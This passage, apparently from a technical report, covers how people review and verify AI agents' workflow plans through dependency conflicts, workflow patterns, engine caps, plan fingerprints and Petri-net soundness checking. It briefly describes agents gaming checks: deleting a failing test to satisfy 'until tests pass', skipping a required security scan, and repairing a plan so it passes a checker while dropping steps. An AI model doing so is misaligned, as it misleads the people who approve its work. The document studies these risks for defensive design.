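Labels for pairs of tools also don't account for the arguments of each call. Two calls to the same file-writing tool conflict only if they write to the same file. The software that runs the calls has the file names, so it can apply Bernstein's conditions to the actual calls just before starting them. For a tool that runs arbitrary commands, such as a test script, the arguments may not show which files the command reads or writes.

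A cautious executor can run read-only calls in parallel and all other calls one at a time. This makes the release repeatable but not necessarily correct, because an executor that runs test before build still puts the practice server in the package.

Tracing would fit well into the release because a person approves the package before anyone else gets it. The software could trace test, scan and build as they run, compare the files they touched, and attach any conflict to the approval request. The approver would then learn at minute 12 that test changed a file while build was using it. Licker and Rice found that their tracer doubled build time, but they expect other tracing methods to add only about 10 percent. If test took twice as long, the release would take 30 minutes instead of 20. A 10 percent slowdown would add one minute.

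### When the shared state is a remote account

After the approval, the steps change things outside the agent's computer. Suppose the release includes a Windows package and a Linux package, each published by a separate step. Both steps update a list of current versions on the project's website. Each reads the list, adds its own line and saves the whole list. If they overlap, both may read the old list, and whichever saves last erases the other's line, even though both steps report success.

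Bernstein's conditions apply here as they do to files, because both steps read and write the list. If the tool's description declares this, a program can find the conflict before the run and add an edge. But if every tool declares only "the website account", all of them appear to conflict and none can overlap. If the description names the list but omits something else that the call changes, the program misses any conflict over it.

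The edge protects the list only from the agent's own steps. It cannot make a colleague wait who is editing the list in a browser at the same moment. Many services guard against this by giving each record a version number and accepting a change only if the number is the same as when the caller read the record. The second publishing step would then get an error instead of erasing a line, and would have to read the list again.

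Tracing carries over only partly to tasks that call outside services. A program placed between the agent and the service can log every request, but the service may do more than the request specifies. If the website emails its subscribers about each new version, the publish task already does part of the notify task's job, and subscribers receive two announcements. The request log shows one call to publish a package and no email. The service's own activity log might show the email, if the agent's owner can read it.

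The nearest equivalent of a sandbox is a restricted credential. A step that should only read the list gets a read-only key, so an undeclared write to the list fails every time, as an undeclared file access does in a hermetic build. Cutting off the network would be simpler and works for scan, but publish needs a connection.

Private copies transfer least well, because an agent can copy a source folder in seconds but usually cannot copy a live account, let its steps change the copies and merge them afterwards. Some services offer drafts or a practice account, which help with rehearsals. With a practice account, though, the danger in the settings file returns, since a step can end up with the wrong address.

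The simplest repair is to change the graph so that only one step in the plan writes to the list. The two publishing steps upload their packages to separate places, and each returns one line of text. A new step waits for both and updates the list once. The edges from the publishing steps to the new step are ordinary data dependencies that a reviewer can see.

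## Reviewing graphs that branch, loop or grow during the run

The two publishing steps that update one list of versions may run in either order, but not at the same time. A plain DAG cannot express this rule, because the steps may overlap if there is no edge between them, and an edge fixes their order. *Workflow Patterns* (van der Aalst, ter Hofstede and colleagues) calls the missing construct interleaved parallel routing. Its example is a bank that, at the end of the year, adds interest to an account and charges credit card costs to it, in any order but never at the same time.

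*Workflow Patterns* is a numbered catalogue of ways to order the activities in a business process. The 2003 version had 20 patterns and a 2006 revision had 43, according to 2008 slides from the YAWL Foundation. Software companies still use the numbers. For example, Camunda, which makes a workflow engine, cites Pattern 14 when it explains how to run a task for every element of a list.

An agent's plan may need to choose one of several branches, repeat some steps until the tests pass, or send one message per customer when the number of customers is unknown until the run. A plain DAG can't express any of these, because each of its steps runs exactly once in a successful run.

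### Choosing one branch

The release graph already has an AND split after fetch and an AND join before approve. An XOR split starts only one of its branches, and the matching XOR join continues as soon as that branch reaches it. Van der Aalst and colleagues call the XOR split exclusive choice and the XOR join simple merge (Patterns 4 and 5).

Suppose the release plan contains three such choices. It runs the quick tests or the full tests, depending on how much code has changed. It publishes to beta testers or to the public, and it announces the new version by email or on the website. The number of possible runs is

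$$2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$$

Whoever approves the graph approves all eight possible runs, including two that publish to the public after only the quick tests. A reviewer who checks each choice separately may miss this, because quick tests are reasonable for a small change and most releases go to the public. If the plan allows the public channel only after the full tests, six runs remain.

The number of possible runs grows much faster than the number of choices. A plan with ten two-way choices has a control-flow complexity of 20 but 1,024 possible runs. Nobody will read them all, so it makes more sense to decide which combinations of choices must never occur and have a program look for those.

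The reviewer also has to know what decides which branch runs. A rule such as "run the full tests if more than 50 lines have changed" always gives the same answer for the same change. If a language model picks the branch during the run, the reviewer can see the possible branches but can't predict which one will run.

Some choices depend on which outside event happens first, such as the approver's answer or a deadline. Van der Aalst and colleagues call this a deferred choice (Pattern 16) and describe a complaints department that sends out a questionnaire and waits two weeks for its return. If the software selects the answer branch or the timeout branch in advance, it may reject forms that arrive in time or wait forever for forms that never come. The release plan should keep both branches open until one of the events happens, and the deadline branch must not lead to publish.

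The type of join matters as much as the type of split. Wei's design, Graph Harness, has an "all_of" join, which waits for every incoming step, and an "any_of" join, which needs only one to succeed and skips the rest. Suppose the planner gives the approve step an any_of join by mistake. The build step finishes first, at minute 6, so the software skips the test and scan steps while they are still running. The person approves at minute 11, and the customers hear about an untested, unscanned package at minute 14. The graph has the same seven steps and eight arrows as the correct one, so a drawing has to show the join type for a reviewer to see the mistake.

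An any_of join can also leave work half done. Wei excludes a third kind of join, partly because stopping a step midway requires some way to undo its partial effects. But the any_of rule also marks steps that are still running as skipped. If a plan uploads the package to two mirror sites and needs only one upload to succeed, the slower upload might still finish after the log has recorded it as skipped. Any_of joins are safer when the steps they join only read data.

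### Repeating until the tests pass

If the tests fail, the agent could correct the code and test again. Drawing this as an arrow back to an earlier step creates a loop, which a DAG does not allow. Van der Aalst and colleagues distinguish structured loops, which have one entry and one exit, from arbitrary cycles, which can have several. They compare structured loops to WHILE loops and arbitrary cycles to GOTO statements. A reviewer will usually find a structured loop easier to follow, because everything that can repeat lies between its entry and its exit.

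The position of those two points matters because the loop has to contain all three steps that use the code. Suppose it contains only test and a new step, fix, in which the agent edits the code. The tests eventually pass on the corrected code, but scan and build ran only once, on the old code, so the approver gets a passing test report and a package that still contains the bug.

A planner can turn a loop with a limit into an ordinary DAG by writing out every round, which programmers call unrolling. With at most three rounds, the unrolled release has 15 steps: three copies each of test, scan and build, two copies of fix, and the four other steps. The table assumes that each fix takes 3 minutes and that only the tests can fail.

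| Rounds allowed | Steps after unrolling | Possible runs | Latest end of a successful release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | minute 20 |
| 3 | 15 | 4 | minute 46 |
| 5 | 23 | 6 | minute 72 |
| no limit | cannot be unrolled | infinitely many | none |

With a limit of three rounds, the release can succeed after the first, second or third round, or stop after the third failure, so there are four possible runs. Without a limit, there are infinitely many possible runs. The reviewer can still approve what one round does, but not how long the release will take, how much the model calls will cost or how much of the code the agent will rewrite.

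"Until the tests pass" is also a risky condition for a step that can edit files, because the agent could meet it by deleting a failing test. The plan should either bar the fix step from changing the tests or show the approver every change to them.

Some software allows repetition that the graph doesn't show. In FLOWer, one of the products that van der Aalst and colleagues examined, every activity has a "redo role", which determines who may undo the activity and jump back to it. If an agent can go back in a similar way, any step in its graph may run again, even though the graph has no loops.

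Loops can also cause errors at joins. If a process started two parallel branches twice, some older engines ran the step after the join once or twice, depending on the order in which the branches finished. In a release, that could mean publishing twice. Van der Aalst and colleagues mention Verve and HP Changengine, which ignored a second signal from a branch that had already arrived.

### One message per customer

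Suppose notify sends each customer a separate message, and the agent has to look up the customers first. The catalogue has four patterns for running several copies of one step.

| Pattern | When somebody can count the copies | Release example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | The number doesn't matter, because nothing waits for the copies | Start the messages and finish the run |
| 13 | When the planner writes the graph | Ask three people for approval |
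| 14 | During the run, before the first copy starts | Message every customer on a list |
| 15 | Only after some copies have started | Also message customers who sign up in the meantime |

Van der Aalst and colleagues illustrate Pattern 15 with an order for 100 computers that arrives in an unknown number of deliveries. After each delivery, somebody has to count the computers to find out whether to expect another.

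Patterns 14 and 15 are forms of dynamic fan-out, since the reviewer approves the graph before anyone knows how many copies it will start. Unrolling works for Pattern 14 if the number has a maximum. Van der Aalst and colleagues use an XOR split to pick the right number of copies and an AND split to start them. For up to three customers, the graph contains one copy of notify on the first branch, two on the second and three on the third, six in total. For up to $n$ customers, it contains

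$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

copies. With a maximum of 1,024 customers, that is 524,800 boxes, which nobody could review. A drawing needs a single box marked "one per customer" instead.

Adding a "list customers" step to the release removes most of the uncertainty. The step runs straight after fetch, and approve waits for it, so the approver sees the exact list at minute 12. The release still takes 20 minutes because the tests take longer than listing the customers. Notify can then use that list, and people who sign up later can wait for the next announcement. This turns Pattern 15 into Pattern 14, and the approver can count the copies before any start.

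### What workflow engines show

Workflow engines handle these constructs differently, which affects how much a reviewer can see.

| System | Branch | Loop | Fan-out | Visible before the run | Visible after the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airflow | A branching task chooses what follows | None in the graph | A task expands over a list | One box for all copies | Each copy, in the grid view |
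| AWS Step Functions | A Choice state | A Choice state that leads back | A Map state | One box for all copies | One shared history or one per copy |
| Temporal | An `if` statement | A `while` statement | Code that starts many tasks | Program code, but no graph | A history of events |
| LangGraph | A conditional edge | A conditional edge that leads back | Parallel copies of a node | The possible routes | Saved snapshots of the state |

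Airflow creates the copies just before they run, according to Apache Airflow's *Dynamic Task Mapping*. By default, it allows at most 1,024. If an earlier task returns a longer list, that task fails and no copies start. With 5,000 customers, nobody would receive a message until a developer raised the limit. This is a good way for a cap to work, because messaging only the first 1,024 customers would leave the job partly done.

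But a cap doesn't catch every wrong count. When a developer gives Airflow two lists, it creates a copy of the task for every combination of their elements. Suppose the plan passes the addresses and names of 30 customers as two separate lists. Airflow creates 30 × 30 = 900 copies, which is below the cap, so each customer gets 30 messages, 29 of them with somebody else's name. Airflow's `zip` function pairs the two lists correctly, but the reviewer sees one notify box in both cases.

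An empty list can cause a different problem. Suppose the release scans each of the program's libraries separately, and a bug makes the step that lists them return nothing. Airflow then marks the scan as skipped. Whether approve still starts depends on its trigger rule, the condition its incoming tasks must meet. Astronomer, a company that sells Airflow services, lists several of these rules. With "none_failed", approve starts even though no library was scanned. It also starts with the stricter-sounding "none_failed_min_one_success", because test and build succeeded. With "none_skipped", it doesn't start.

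That last rule would block a join after an XOR split, though, because one of the branches is always skipped. The plan can avoid this by joining the alternative branches in a separate step with a lenient rule and keeping a strict rule on the approve step.

AWS Step Functions is Amazon's workflow service. In an AWS example, a Choice state checks an order's payment, and a Map state then runs three steps for each item, which check availability, prepare the delivery and start it. In an order with 20 items, the one Map state stands for 60 steps.

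AWS's *Map workflow state* describes two modes. Inline mode runs up to 40 copies at once and records them all in the main workflow's history, which can hold 25,000 entries. Distributed mode runs up to 10,000 at once, each as a separate workflow with its own history. It suits large jobs, but a reviewer confirming that each customer got exactly one message may need a program to check thousands of histories.

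AWS's *Using Map state in Inline mode in Step Functions workflows* explains that the MaxConcurrency setting limits how many copies run in parallel. A reviewer could easily mistake it for a limit on the total. With 5,000 customers and a value of 10, all 5,000 still get a message. If each message takes a second, sending them all takes a little over eight minutes, and someone who notices a broken link after one minute can still stop 4,400 of them. In distributed mode, AWS runs 10,000 copies in parallel unless the developer specifies a number, so all the messages would go out almost at once.

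Temporal has no graph to review in advance. Developers write the workflow as ordinary program code, and the reviewer has to read that code to find the branches and loops. LangGraph, a library for building agents as graphs, can draw the possible routes, but Wei notes that a language model's output can determine the route during the run. Wei also reports that programs can add or remove nodes while a LangGraph graph is running, so an earlier drawing may no longer match the graph.

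Airflow does not allow a fan-out inside a group of tasks that already fans out. Its developers say nested fan-outs would not be hard to build but would make the user interface much more complex. The same rule would help people who review agents' plans, because nesting multiplies two fan-out sizes that reviewers don't know yet.

### Should the graph be allowed to change?

In Graph Harness, the steps and edges of a plan version never change. If the agent needs a different graph, the planner has to write a new version. Software can therefore check the whole graph before it runs, and anyone who reads the log can match each action to one version of the plan.

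Wei gives up some flexibility in return. Steps cannot create further steps, and the shape of the graph cannot otherwise change during a run. A plan that sends one message per customer only fits if the planner already knows the number of customers or puts all the sending inside a single step. Using a single step is worse for a reviewer than a visible fan-out, because it hides the repetition in the code.

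Wei recommends an agent loop or a more flexible system such as LangGraph for exploratory work, which a fixed graph doesn't suit. People objected to complete plans long before there were AI agents. *Workflow Patterns*, by van der Aalst and ter Hofstede, describes writing a full workflow design as complicated and time-consuming, and says the limits of the workflow language often make it harder. OpenAI's 2025 guide to building agents similarly calls fully declared graphs cumbersome for work that keeps changing.

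Few existing measurements could settle the dispute. Wei's paper has no experiments, but it cites results from other systems. Routine, which turns a model's plan into a structured script before running it, raised the accuracy of multi-step tool calls from 41 to 96 percent in business settings, which supports planning in advance. On the other side, DynTaskMAS, which changes its task graph during the run, cut running times by 21 to 33 percent. Task-Decoupled Planning, which can also add and remove sub-tasks during the run, used up to 82 percent fewer tokens. Wei attributes that saving to giving each sub-task its own context, so it is weak evidence on whether graphs should change. None of these results, as Wei reports them, compares a fixed graph with a changing one on the same tasks.

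Wei also looked for agents stuck in endless cycles of failed repairs, and found them in three of the four projects built on flexible graphs. None turned up in the seven projects that use state machines, which move between a fixed set of states by explicit rules. These numbers are tiny, and Wei admits that the classification was subjective. Wei's proposed experiment wouldn't settle the matter either, because it compares four kinds of agent loop with three versions of Graph Harness, and none of these seven groups can change its graph freely during a run.

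Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) support a compromise in *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, a broader survey of 77 papers and other resources on agent workflows. They conclude that a fixed graph is often enough when the possible steps are limited, the results are easy to check, and the same kind of job recurs. A fixed graph is then also cheaper and easier to debug. They call this a pattern across papers rather than a law, but the release meets all three conditions. For other work, they recommend giving the agent only as much flexibility as the task needs, since each increase makes the agent harder to check, stop and keep within a budget.

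### What the reviewer can approve

The survey by Yue and colleagues distinguishes the template (the reusable design) from the realized graph (the structure used in one run) and the trace (the record of what happened). If the release has 300 customers, the template's single notify box becomes 300 boxes in the realized graph. Somebody who approves the plan before the run usually sees only the template.

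The simplest protection is for the reviewer to cap the rounds of a loop, the copies in a fan-out and the total cost. The caps should be close to what the reviewer expects. If the program has about 300 customers, a cap of 350 would catch a list that accidentally includes everyone who ever visited the website, but Airflow's default of 1,024 might not. AgentConductor, one of the systems in the survey, rewrites its own graph after each failure until it succeeds or runs out of budget. A spending cap is essential there, but it doesn't limit what the agent does with the money.

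For repeated work, the reviewer can approve a template together with the variations it allows. Yue and colleagues describe systems that start with a large graph and switch on only the parts each request needs. Such a system can never add a step that nobody approved, but it can leave steps out, and one designed to save money may skip the security scan as unnecessary. The template should therefore mark scan and approve as steps that every run must include. Before a run starts, a program can compare the realized graph with the template and check the other rules, for example that every copy of notify waits for publish and uses the same text.

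Changes outside the template need fresh approval, including the new graphs that LLMCompiler's planner writes when the first plan isn't enough. The reviewer should see what changed and which steps have already finished, because revising the plan can't undo a finished step such as publishing a package. If the agent writes a new version after each failed test, the reviewer may get several requests in an hour and start accepting them without reading. Putting a bounded loop in the first version avoids this, since one approval then covers all the rounds.

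Fresh approval works only if the software can identify exactly which version of the graph the reviewer accepted, and a version number may not be enough. In Graph Harness, a version fixes the steps and edges, but the recovery system can change a failed step's configuration, including its action, without creating a new version. Suppose the publish step fails because the website rejects its password. The recovery system could switch to another account, and the package might end up on a different site while the graph keeps the version number the reviewer approved.

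A safer method is to compute a fingerprint of the whole plan, a short code that changes whenever any part of the text changes. The text should include the arguments, join types, caps and conditions as well as the steps and edges. The engine stores the fingerprint with the approval and compares it with the current plan's fingerprint before each step that has lasting effects. For the approve step inside the release, the engine can likewise record the fingerprint of the package the person examined. If the agent rebuilds the package afterwards, the publish step does not upload the new package until somebody approves it.

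## Checking that every run can finish

A fingerprint shows that the engine is running the approved plan, but that plan may still be faulty. If it has choices and loops, a run can take a route that the reviewer never traced and get stuck halfway or publish the same package three times. Researchers who study business processes have written programs that look for such routes. The programs translate the plan into a Petri net, a diagram with exact rules for what can happen next, and then work out which states a run can reach.

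### Tokens that move through a net

A Petri net consists of places (circles) and transitions (squares). Each arrow runs either from a place to a transition or from a transition to a place. A place can hold any number of tokens, drawn as black dots. A transition can fire when every place with an arrow to that transition holds at least one token. Firing removes one token from each of those places and adds one to each place that the transition's arrows point to. If several transitions can fire, any of them may fire first. The marking, which is the number of tokens in each place, describes the state of the net.

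In the translated release, each step is a transition and each edge is a place, with an added place called start before fetch and another called end after notify. There are seven transitions and ten places. The run begins with one token in start. Fetch removes it and adds one token to each of the places in front of test, scan and build. Test uses up its token and adds one to the place between test and approve, and scan and build do the same on their branches. Approve needs a token from all three branches, so it can't fire until the slowest has finished. It replaces the three tokens with one, and the run finishes with a single token in end.

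A token between test and approve means that the tests have finished and the approver has not yet used the result. The net doesn't model time, so it shows which task orders are possible but not that the release takes 20 minutes.

The release can be in only 12 states. One is the start, eight cover the combinations of test, scan and build that may have finished after fetch, and the last three follow approve, publish and notify. A program can list and check all 12.

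### What soundness requires

In *Verification of Workflow Nets*, Wil van der Aalst identified a class of Petri nets suited to business procedures, called workflow nets. A workflow net has one start place with no incoming arrows and one end place with no outgoing arrows, and every other place and transition lies on a route from start to end. The survey *Soundness of Workflow Nets*, by van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues, gives three conditions that make such a net sound.

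| Condition | Meaning | What can happen without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Option to complete | From every state that a run can reach, some continuation leads to one token in end and none elsewhere | The run gets stuck, or circles in a loop with no way out |
| Proper completion | When end holds a token, all other places are empty | Steps go on running after the plan has officially finished |
| No dead transitions | Every step takes place in at least one possible run | The drawing shows a step that can never happen |

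In symbols, $M \to^* M'$ means that some sequence of firings leads from marking $M$ to marking $M'$, and $[\text{end}]$ is the marking with one token in end and none elsewhere. The conditions are then

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\text{if } [\text{start}] \to^* M, \text{ then } M \to^* [\text{end}] \\
&\text{if } [\text{start}] \to^* M \text{ and } M \ge [\text{end}], \text{ then } M = [\text{end}] \\
&\text{for every transition } t, \text{ some } M \text{ with } [\text{start}] \to^* M \text{ allows } t \text{ to fire}
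\end{aligned}
$$

The option to complete implies proper completion. Suppose the place end holds a token while another token remains elsewhere. Every transition adds at least one token, so firing can move or multiply the leftover token but never remove it. The net can then never reach the marking $[\text{end}]$, which violates the option to complete.

Dead steps are a particular problem for reviewers, who may approve a plan because it contains a security scan. If no run can reach that scan, the graph is more misleading than one that omits it.

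### Why a plain task graph always passes

If a DAG has one first step and one last step, and every step runs once, a run can always continue until every step has fired. In the DAG's Petri net, the place for each edge has one arrow in and one arrow out, so only one transition can fill it and only one can empty it. In a topological order of the steps, the earliest step that has not fired waits only for steps before it, which have all fired. Each of those steps left it a token that no other step can take, so it can fire now.

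By repeating the argument, we can fire every remaining step. No step fires twice, because nothing refills the start place. The last step cannot fire before the others, since they all lead to it. Once it has fired, each edge's place has received one token and lost it, so the only token left is in end, and all three conditions hold.

If a plan has several first or last steps, an empty step can be added at the start or end to join them. The faulty plan with `publish($4)`, for example, ends in two steps, approve and notify, which `finish()` joins. That plan is sound, although it publishes the package before anybody has approved it. For plain DAGs, the soundness test finds nothing that the earlier checks for cycles and loose ends would miss. It becomes useful when a plan contains choices, loops or cancelled steps.

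### Joins that do not match their splits

In a Petri net, a transition with several arrows out is an AND split, and a transition with several arrows in is an AND join. A place with several arrows out is an XOR split, because only one of the transitions that follow it can consume its token. A place with several arrows in is an XOR join.

Suppose the release runs either the quick tests or the full tests, and the planner draws an arrow from each to the approve task. The choice is an XOR split, so only one set of tests runs. But approve is an AND join that waits for both, so it never starts and the run cannot finish.

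| What fires | Where the tokens are afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| nothing yet | start |
| fetch | waiting to test, waiting to scan, waiting to build |
| quick tests | quick report, waiting to scan, waiting to build |
| scan | quick report, scan report, waiting to build |
| build | quick report, scan report, package |

Approve needs a token in "full report" as well as one in "quick report". Only the full tests can put a token in "full report", and the quick tests have already taken the token they need. No task can fire, so the run never finishes. If the agent picks the full tests instead, the quick report is missing and the run gets stuck in the same way. The plan therefore fails the option to complete, and approve, publish and notify are all dead. Letting both kinds of test put their tokens in one place called "test report" fixes this.

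Some workflow engines would not wait forever here. In Airflow, the outcome depends on the approve task's trigger rule. A translation of a plan into a net must therefore reflect both the drawing and the rules of the engine that will run the plan.

The opposite mistake is to close an AND split with an XOR join. Here test, scan and build all run, but each puts its token into the same place, "results", and approve needs only one token from that place.

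| What fires | Where the tokens are afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| fetch | waiting to test, waiting to scan, waiting to build |
| build | waiting to test, waiting to scan, results |
| approve | waiting to test, waiting to scan, approved |
| publish | waiting to test, waiting to scan, published |
| notify | waiting to test, waiting to scan, end |
| scan | waiting to test, results, end |
| approve, publish, notify | waiting to test, two in end |
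| test | results, two in end |
| approve, publish, notify | three in end |

Proper completion fails the first time notify fires, because two branches still hold tokens. If the approver handles one request at a time, the run publishes the package at minutes 12, 17 and 22, and customers get three announcements. The approver gives the first approval without a test report or a scan report.

This mistake is easy to make when moving a plan between tools. In a task graph, the approve step waits for all three steps with arrows into it. In BPMN, the most common notation for business process diagrams, a task with three incoming arrows and no join symbol starts once for each arrow. If the release plan were copied into BPMN arrow by arrow, it would publish the release three times.

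The SAP reference model, one of the collections behind the seven drawing guidelines, contains a real example. In its diagram for creating quality certificates, an AND split starts two branches that meet at an XOR join. Mendling, Verbeek and colleagues (2007) examined this diagram in *Detection and Prediction of Errors in EPCs of the SAP Reference*. Their tool could find the mismatch, but they leave the repair to the process owner, because either the split or the join could be wrong.

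An agent that repairs its own plan could easily choose the wrong fix. In the release plan, it could change the split after fetch to an XOR split, which matches the XOR join and makes the plan sound. The checker would then accept a plan that does only one of testing, scanning and building before it asks for approval, so a reviewer still needs to look at repairs that pass the check.

### Failed tests and cancelled steps

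The proof for plain task graphs assumes that every step succeeds. Suppose the tests can fail, in which case a new step called stop ends the run. By the time the tests fail at minute 12, scan and build have each left a token in front of approve, and approve will never use them. Stop puts a token in end while those two remain, so proper completion fails. The leftover tokens represent a scan report and an unapproved package, and no later step will deal with either.

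A weaker test, called lazy soundness, would accept this plan because it allows leftover tokens as long as end receives exactly one. That may be good enough if the leftovers are temporary files, but not if a later run could pick up the abandoned package.

One repair is to add a step that collects all three results before the choice between approve and stop. This makes the net sound and adds no time if the tests run for their full 10 minutes, because they take longest. If they fail at minute 3, though, waiting for the scan wastes five minutes. Alternatively, stop can cancel whatever is still running. In a Petri net, a reset arc does this by emptying a place when a transition fires. The any_of joins in Wei's Graph Harness need reset arcs too, because they skip the remaining branches once one has succeeded.

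A reset removes a token instantly, but a real build may keep writing files for a while after the engine cancels it. The net therefore shows only that the plan no longer needs the build.

If the agent repairs the code after each failed test and tries again, the net is sound as long as a passing test leads out of the loop. Soundness requires that the run can finish from every state, not that it will. Van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues assume that a run will eventually take the exit. They call this reasonable for business processes, where applications, people or outside events make the choices, and point out that without it every net with a loop would be unsound. The assumption is less safe for an agent, because a model that has misunderstood a bug may fail in the same way every time. The plan therefore still needs a cap on the number of rounds. The cap needs its own exit too, because the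 run gets stuck if the last permitted failure leads to a step with no route to end.

### Linking the end back to the start

Checking three conditions for every state is awkward, but van der Aalst replaced them with two properties that Petri net researchers already knew how to test. His method adds one transition that takes a token from end and puts it back in start, so that a finished run begins again. The original workflow net is sound exactly when this linked net is live and bounded.

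A net is live if every transition can still fire later, whatever has happened so far. It is bounded if the number of tokens can't grow without limit, which is the same as having finitely many reachable states.

For the first half of the proof, suppose that the workflow net is sound. When a token reaches end, every other place is empty, so the new transition can only return the net to its initial state. The run can therefore finish from any state, start again and fire any transition, so the linked net is live. Now suppose that tokens could pile up without limit. The net could then go from some state to another with the same tokens plus extra ones. Some sequence of firings leads from the first state to a single token in end. The same sequence works from the second state, because extra tokens never prevent a transition from firing, but it leaves the extra tokens behind. That contradicts proper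 completion, so the linked net must be bounded.

For the other half, suppose the linked net is live and bounded. The new transition can always fire again, so every state can lead to one with a token in end. If other tokens remained then, each round would start with more extra tokens than the last, and their number would grow without limit. Since the net is bounded, the token in end must be the only one. The original net therefore has both the option to complete and proper completion, and liveness rules out dead transitions.

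In the faulty release whose choice of tests ends in an AND join, no token ever reaches end, so the new transition can't fire and the linked net is not live. In the other, which has the XOR join, one token in start becomes three in end. The next two rounds turn these into nine and then 27, so the linked net is not bounded.

### How hard the check can be

The simplest program lists every reachable state. With $n$ parallel steps between fetch and approve, the release has

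$$2^n + 4$$

states, which is 12 for three steps and 1,048,580 for 20. A computer can still handle a million, but 50 parallel steps would put such a list out of reach.

How well a cleverer program can do depends on the kind of net. In a free-choice net, any two transitions that share one input place share all of them. For example, the plan that collects the three results and then chooses between approve and stop is a free-choice net, because both steps need only the token from the collecting step. It would not be free-choice if approve needed the package and "tests passed" while stop needed the package and "tests failed", because the two steps would share only one of their inputs. Plans that use only AND and XOR connectors are essentially free-choice nets.

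| Kind of plan | Question | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free-choice net | Is it sound? | Polynomial time |
| Any workflow net | Is it sound for one run? | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Any workflow net | Is it sound for any number of runs sharing the net? | PSPACE-complete |
| Workflow net with reset arcs | Either question | Undecidable |

Polynomial time means the work grows like a fixed power of the size of the net, which is usually manageable. A PSPACE problem can be solved with memory that grows like such a power, while an EXPSPACE problem may need memory that grows exponentially. "Complete" means the problem is as hard as any in its class.

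*The complexity of soundness in workflow nets* (Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt, 2022) settled the middle two rows after about two decades of uncertainty. Classical soundness is EXPSPACE-hard, as earlier papers had claimed, but their argument for it was flawed. They reasoned that it must be because testing liveness and testing boundedness each are, but testing both together can be easier than testing either alone. In free-choice nets, for instance, testing boundedness alone is EXPSPACE-complete, but a program can test liveness and boundedness together in polynomial time.

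Blondin and colleagues also found that generalised soundness, the stronger property, is easier to test. A net has this property if, for every number $k$, $k$ tokens in start can always become exactly $k$ tokens in end. A net that fails for some $k$ must already fail for a fairly small one, and the test avoids the computationally demanding check for boundedness.

Generalised soundness is less useful for agents than it may appear, because tokens are interchangeable. If two releases share one net, the approve task can combine the test report for version 2.4 with the package for version 2.5, and this still counts as a proper run. An engine should give each run its own copy of the graph, so that checking one run is enough.

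When steps can cancel others, soundness is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine it correctly for every net. *Soundness of Workflow Nets with Reset Arcs is Undecidable!*, by van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues, proved this. The linking theorem fails for these nets because a reset can remove any number of extra tokens, so a net can be sound without being bounded. In *Soundness of reset workflow nets*, Blondin, Finkel and colleagues (2024) proved that generalised soundness, which is soundness for every number of runs, is also undecidable. They also gave a procedure that always stops and correctly reports either that a net is sound for one run or that it is unsound for some number of runs. In the worst case, the procedure takes far too long to be practical.

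These results matter less for a typical release than for nets in general. The version in which stop cancels the scan and the build has only 16 states, and a program can check all of them. Undecidability applies to the whole class of nets, including those in which tokens can pile up forever. An agent's plan with caps on its loops and fan-outs has finitely many states, though possibly a great many.

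Caps also help with dynamic fan-out. An ordinary Petri net can't test whether a place is empty, so if the number of messages is unknown, a step that should wait until every customer has received one may fire too early. An inhibitor arc, which lets a transition fire only when a certain place is empty, adds this test but makes most soundness questions undecidable. If the number of messages is fixed at 350, the waiting step can be a transition that takes 350 tokens at once. Tokens are interchangeable, so the checker only has to count how many messages have gone out, which gives 351 possibilities instead of $2^{350}$.

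### How often real process models fail

Published error rates for the same 604 diagrams in the SAP collection range from 5.6 to 20.9 percent. The collection was meant as a blueprint for companies installing SAP's software.

The lower figure comes from Mendling, Verbeek and colleagues, who found errors in 34 diagrams and describe this as a lower bound. They tested for relaxed soundness, which only requires every step to take part in at least one run that finishes properly, even if other runs don't. They chose this weaker test because people often draw the normal course of a process and leave out the exceptions. *A quantitative analysis of faulty EPCs in the SAP reference model* reports the same 34 diagrams, so it is not independent evidence.

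The higher figure comes from *Understanding the Occurrence of Errors in Process Models based on Metrics*, by Mendling, Neumann and van der Aalst. They used a stricter test, in which every reachable state must have a way to finish, and found errors in 126 of the 604 diagrams. The 2024 paper on cancellation cites this figure as "over 20%" from the survey on soundness, which reports both figures.

The stricter study covered four collections, all of which practitioners had drawn.

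| Collection | Diagrams | With errors | Share (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAP reference model | 604 | 126 | 20.9 |
| German service-sector project | 381 | 37 | 9.7 |
| Austrian financial industry | 935 | 31 | 3.3 |
| Three consulting companies | 83 | 21 | 25.3 |
| All four | 2,003 | 215 | 10.7 |

The financial diagrams had the most regular structure and the lowest error rate. Across all four collections, diagrams with errors averaged 43 elements, compared with 18 for those without.

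Another study, *Analysis on Demand*, checked 735 industrial process models from financial services, telecommunications and other fields. According to slides from a talk by Fahland, only half were sound. Rates this far apart suggest that process models have no typical error rate, and none of these studies measured plans written by agents.

The stricter test is right for a plan that software will execute. An office worker who reaches a dead end in a diagram can ask a colleague, but software will follow the bad route whenever the data lead there. Errors in a diagram that nobody runs directly may go unnoticed for years, which could explain some of the high error rates.

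*An Empirical Study of Error Patterns in Industrial Business Process Models* found that most syntax errors in BPMN diagrams from industry were either nodes missing an incoming or outgoing arrow, or several arrows running directly into or out of a task. In the release, the approval that leads nowhere is an example of the first error, and the three arrows that start approve three times are an example of the second.

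### Checkers in practice

Tools avoid listing every state where they can. Many begin with reduction rules, which replace part of a net with something smaller without changing whether the net is sound. In the release, test, scan and build are parallel steps between the same two neighbours, so a rule can merge them into one. Other rules then shorten the resulting straight line until only start, one transition and end remain, and any net that reduces to this form is sound.

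If the net can't be reduced far enough, the tool has to check what remains in another way. Van Dongen, Jansen-Vullers and colleagues (2006) first reduced SAP's diagrams, then combined state listing, algebraic calculation and human judgement.

*Verifying generalised and structural soundness of workflow nets via relaxations* (Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt, 2022) proposes a faster test for unsound nets that are hard to reduce. The test lets transitions move fractions of tokens. In the release with the choice of tests, half a token could go to the quick tests and half to the full tests, so approve could half fire. But scan and build each supply a whole token, and half of each would be left over, so the net can't finish properly even with fractions and the test reports it as unsound. The test is exact for free-choice nets but can miss faults in others.

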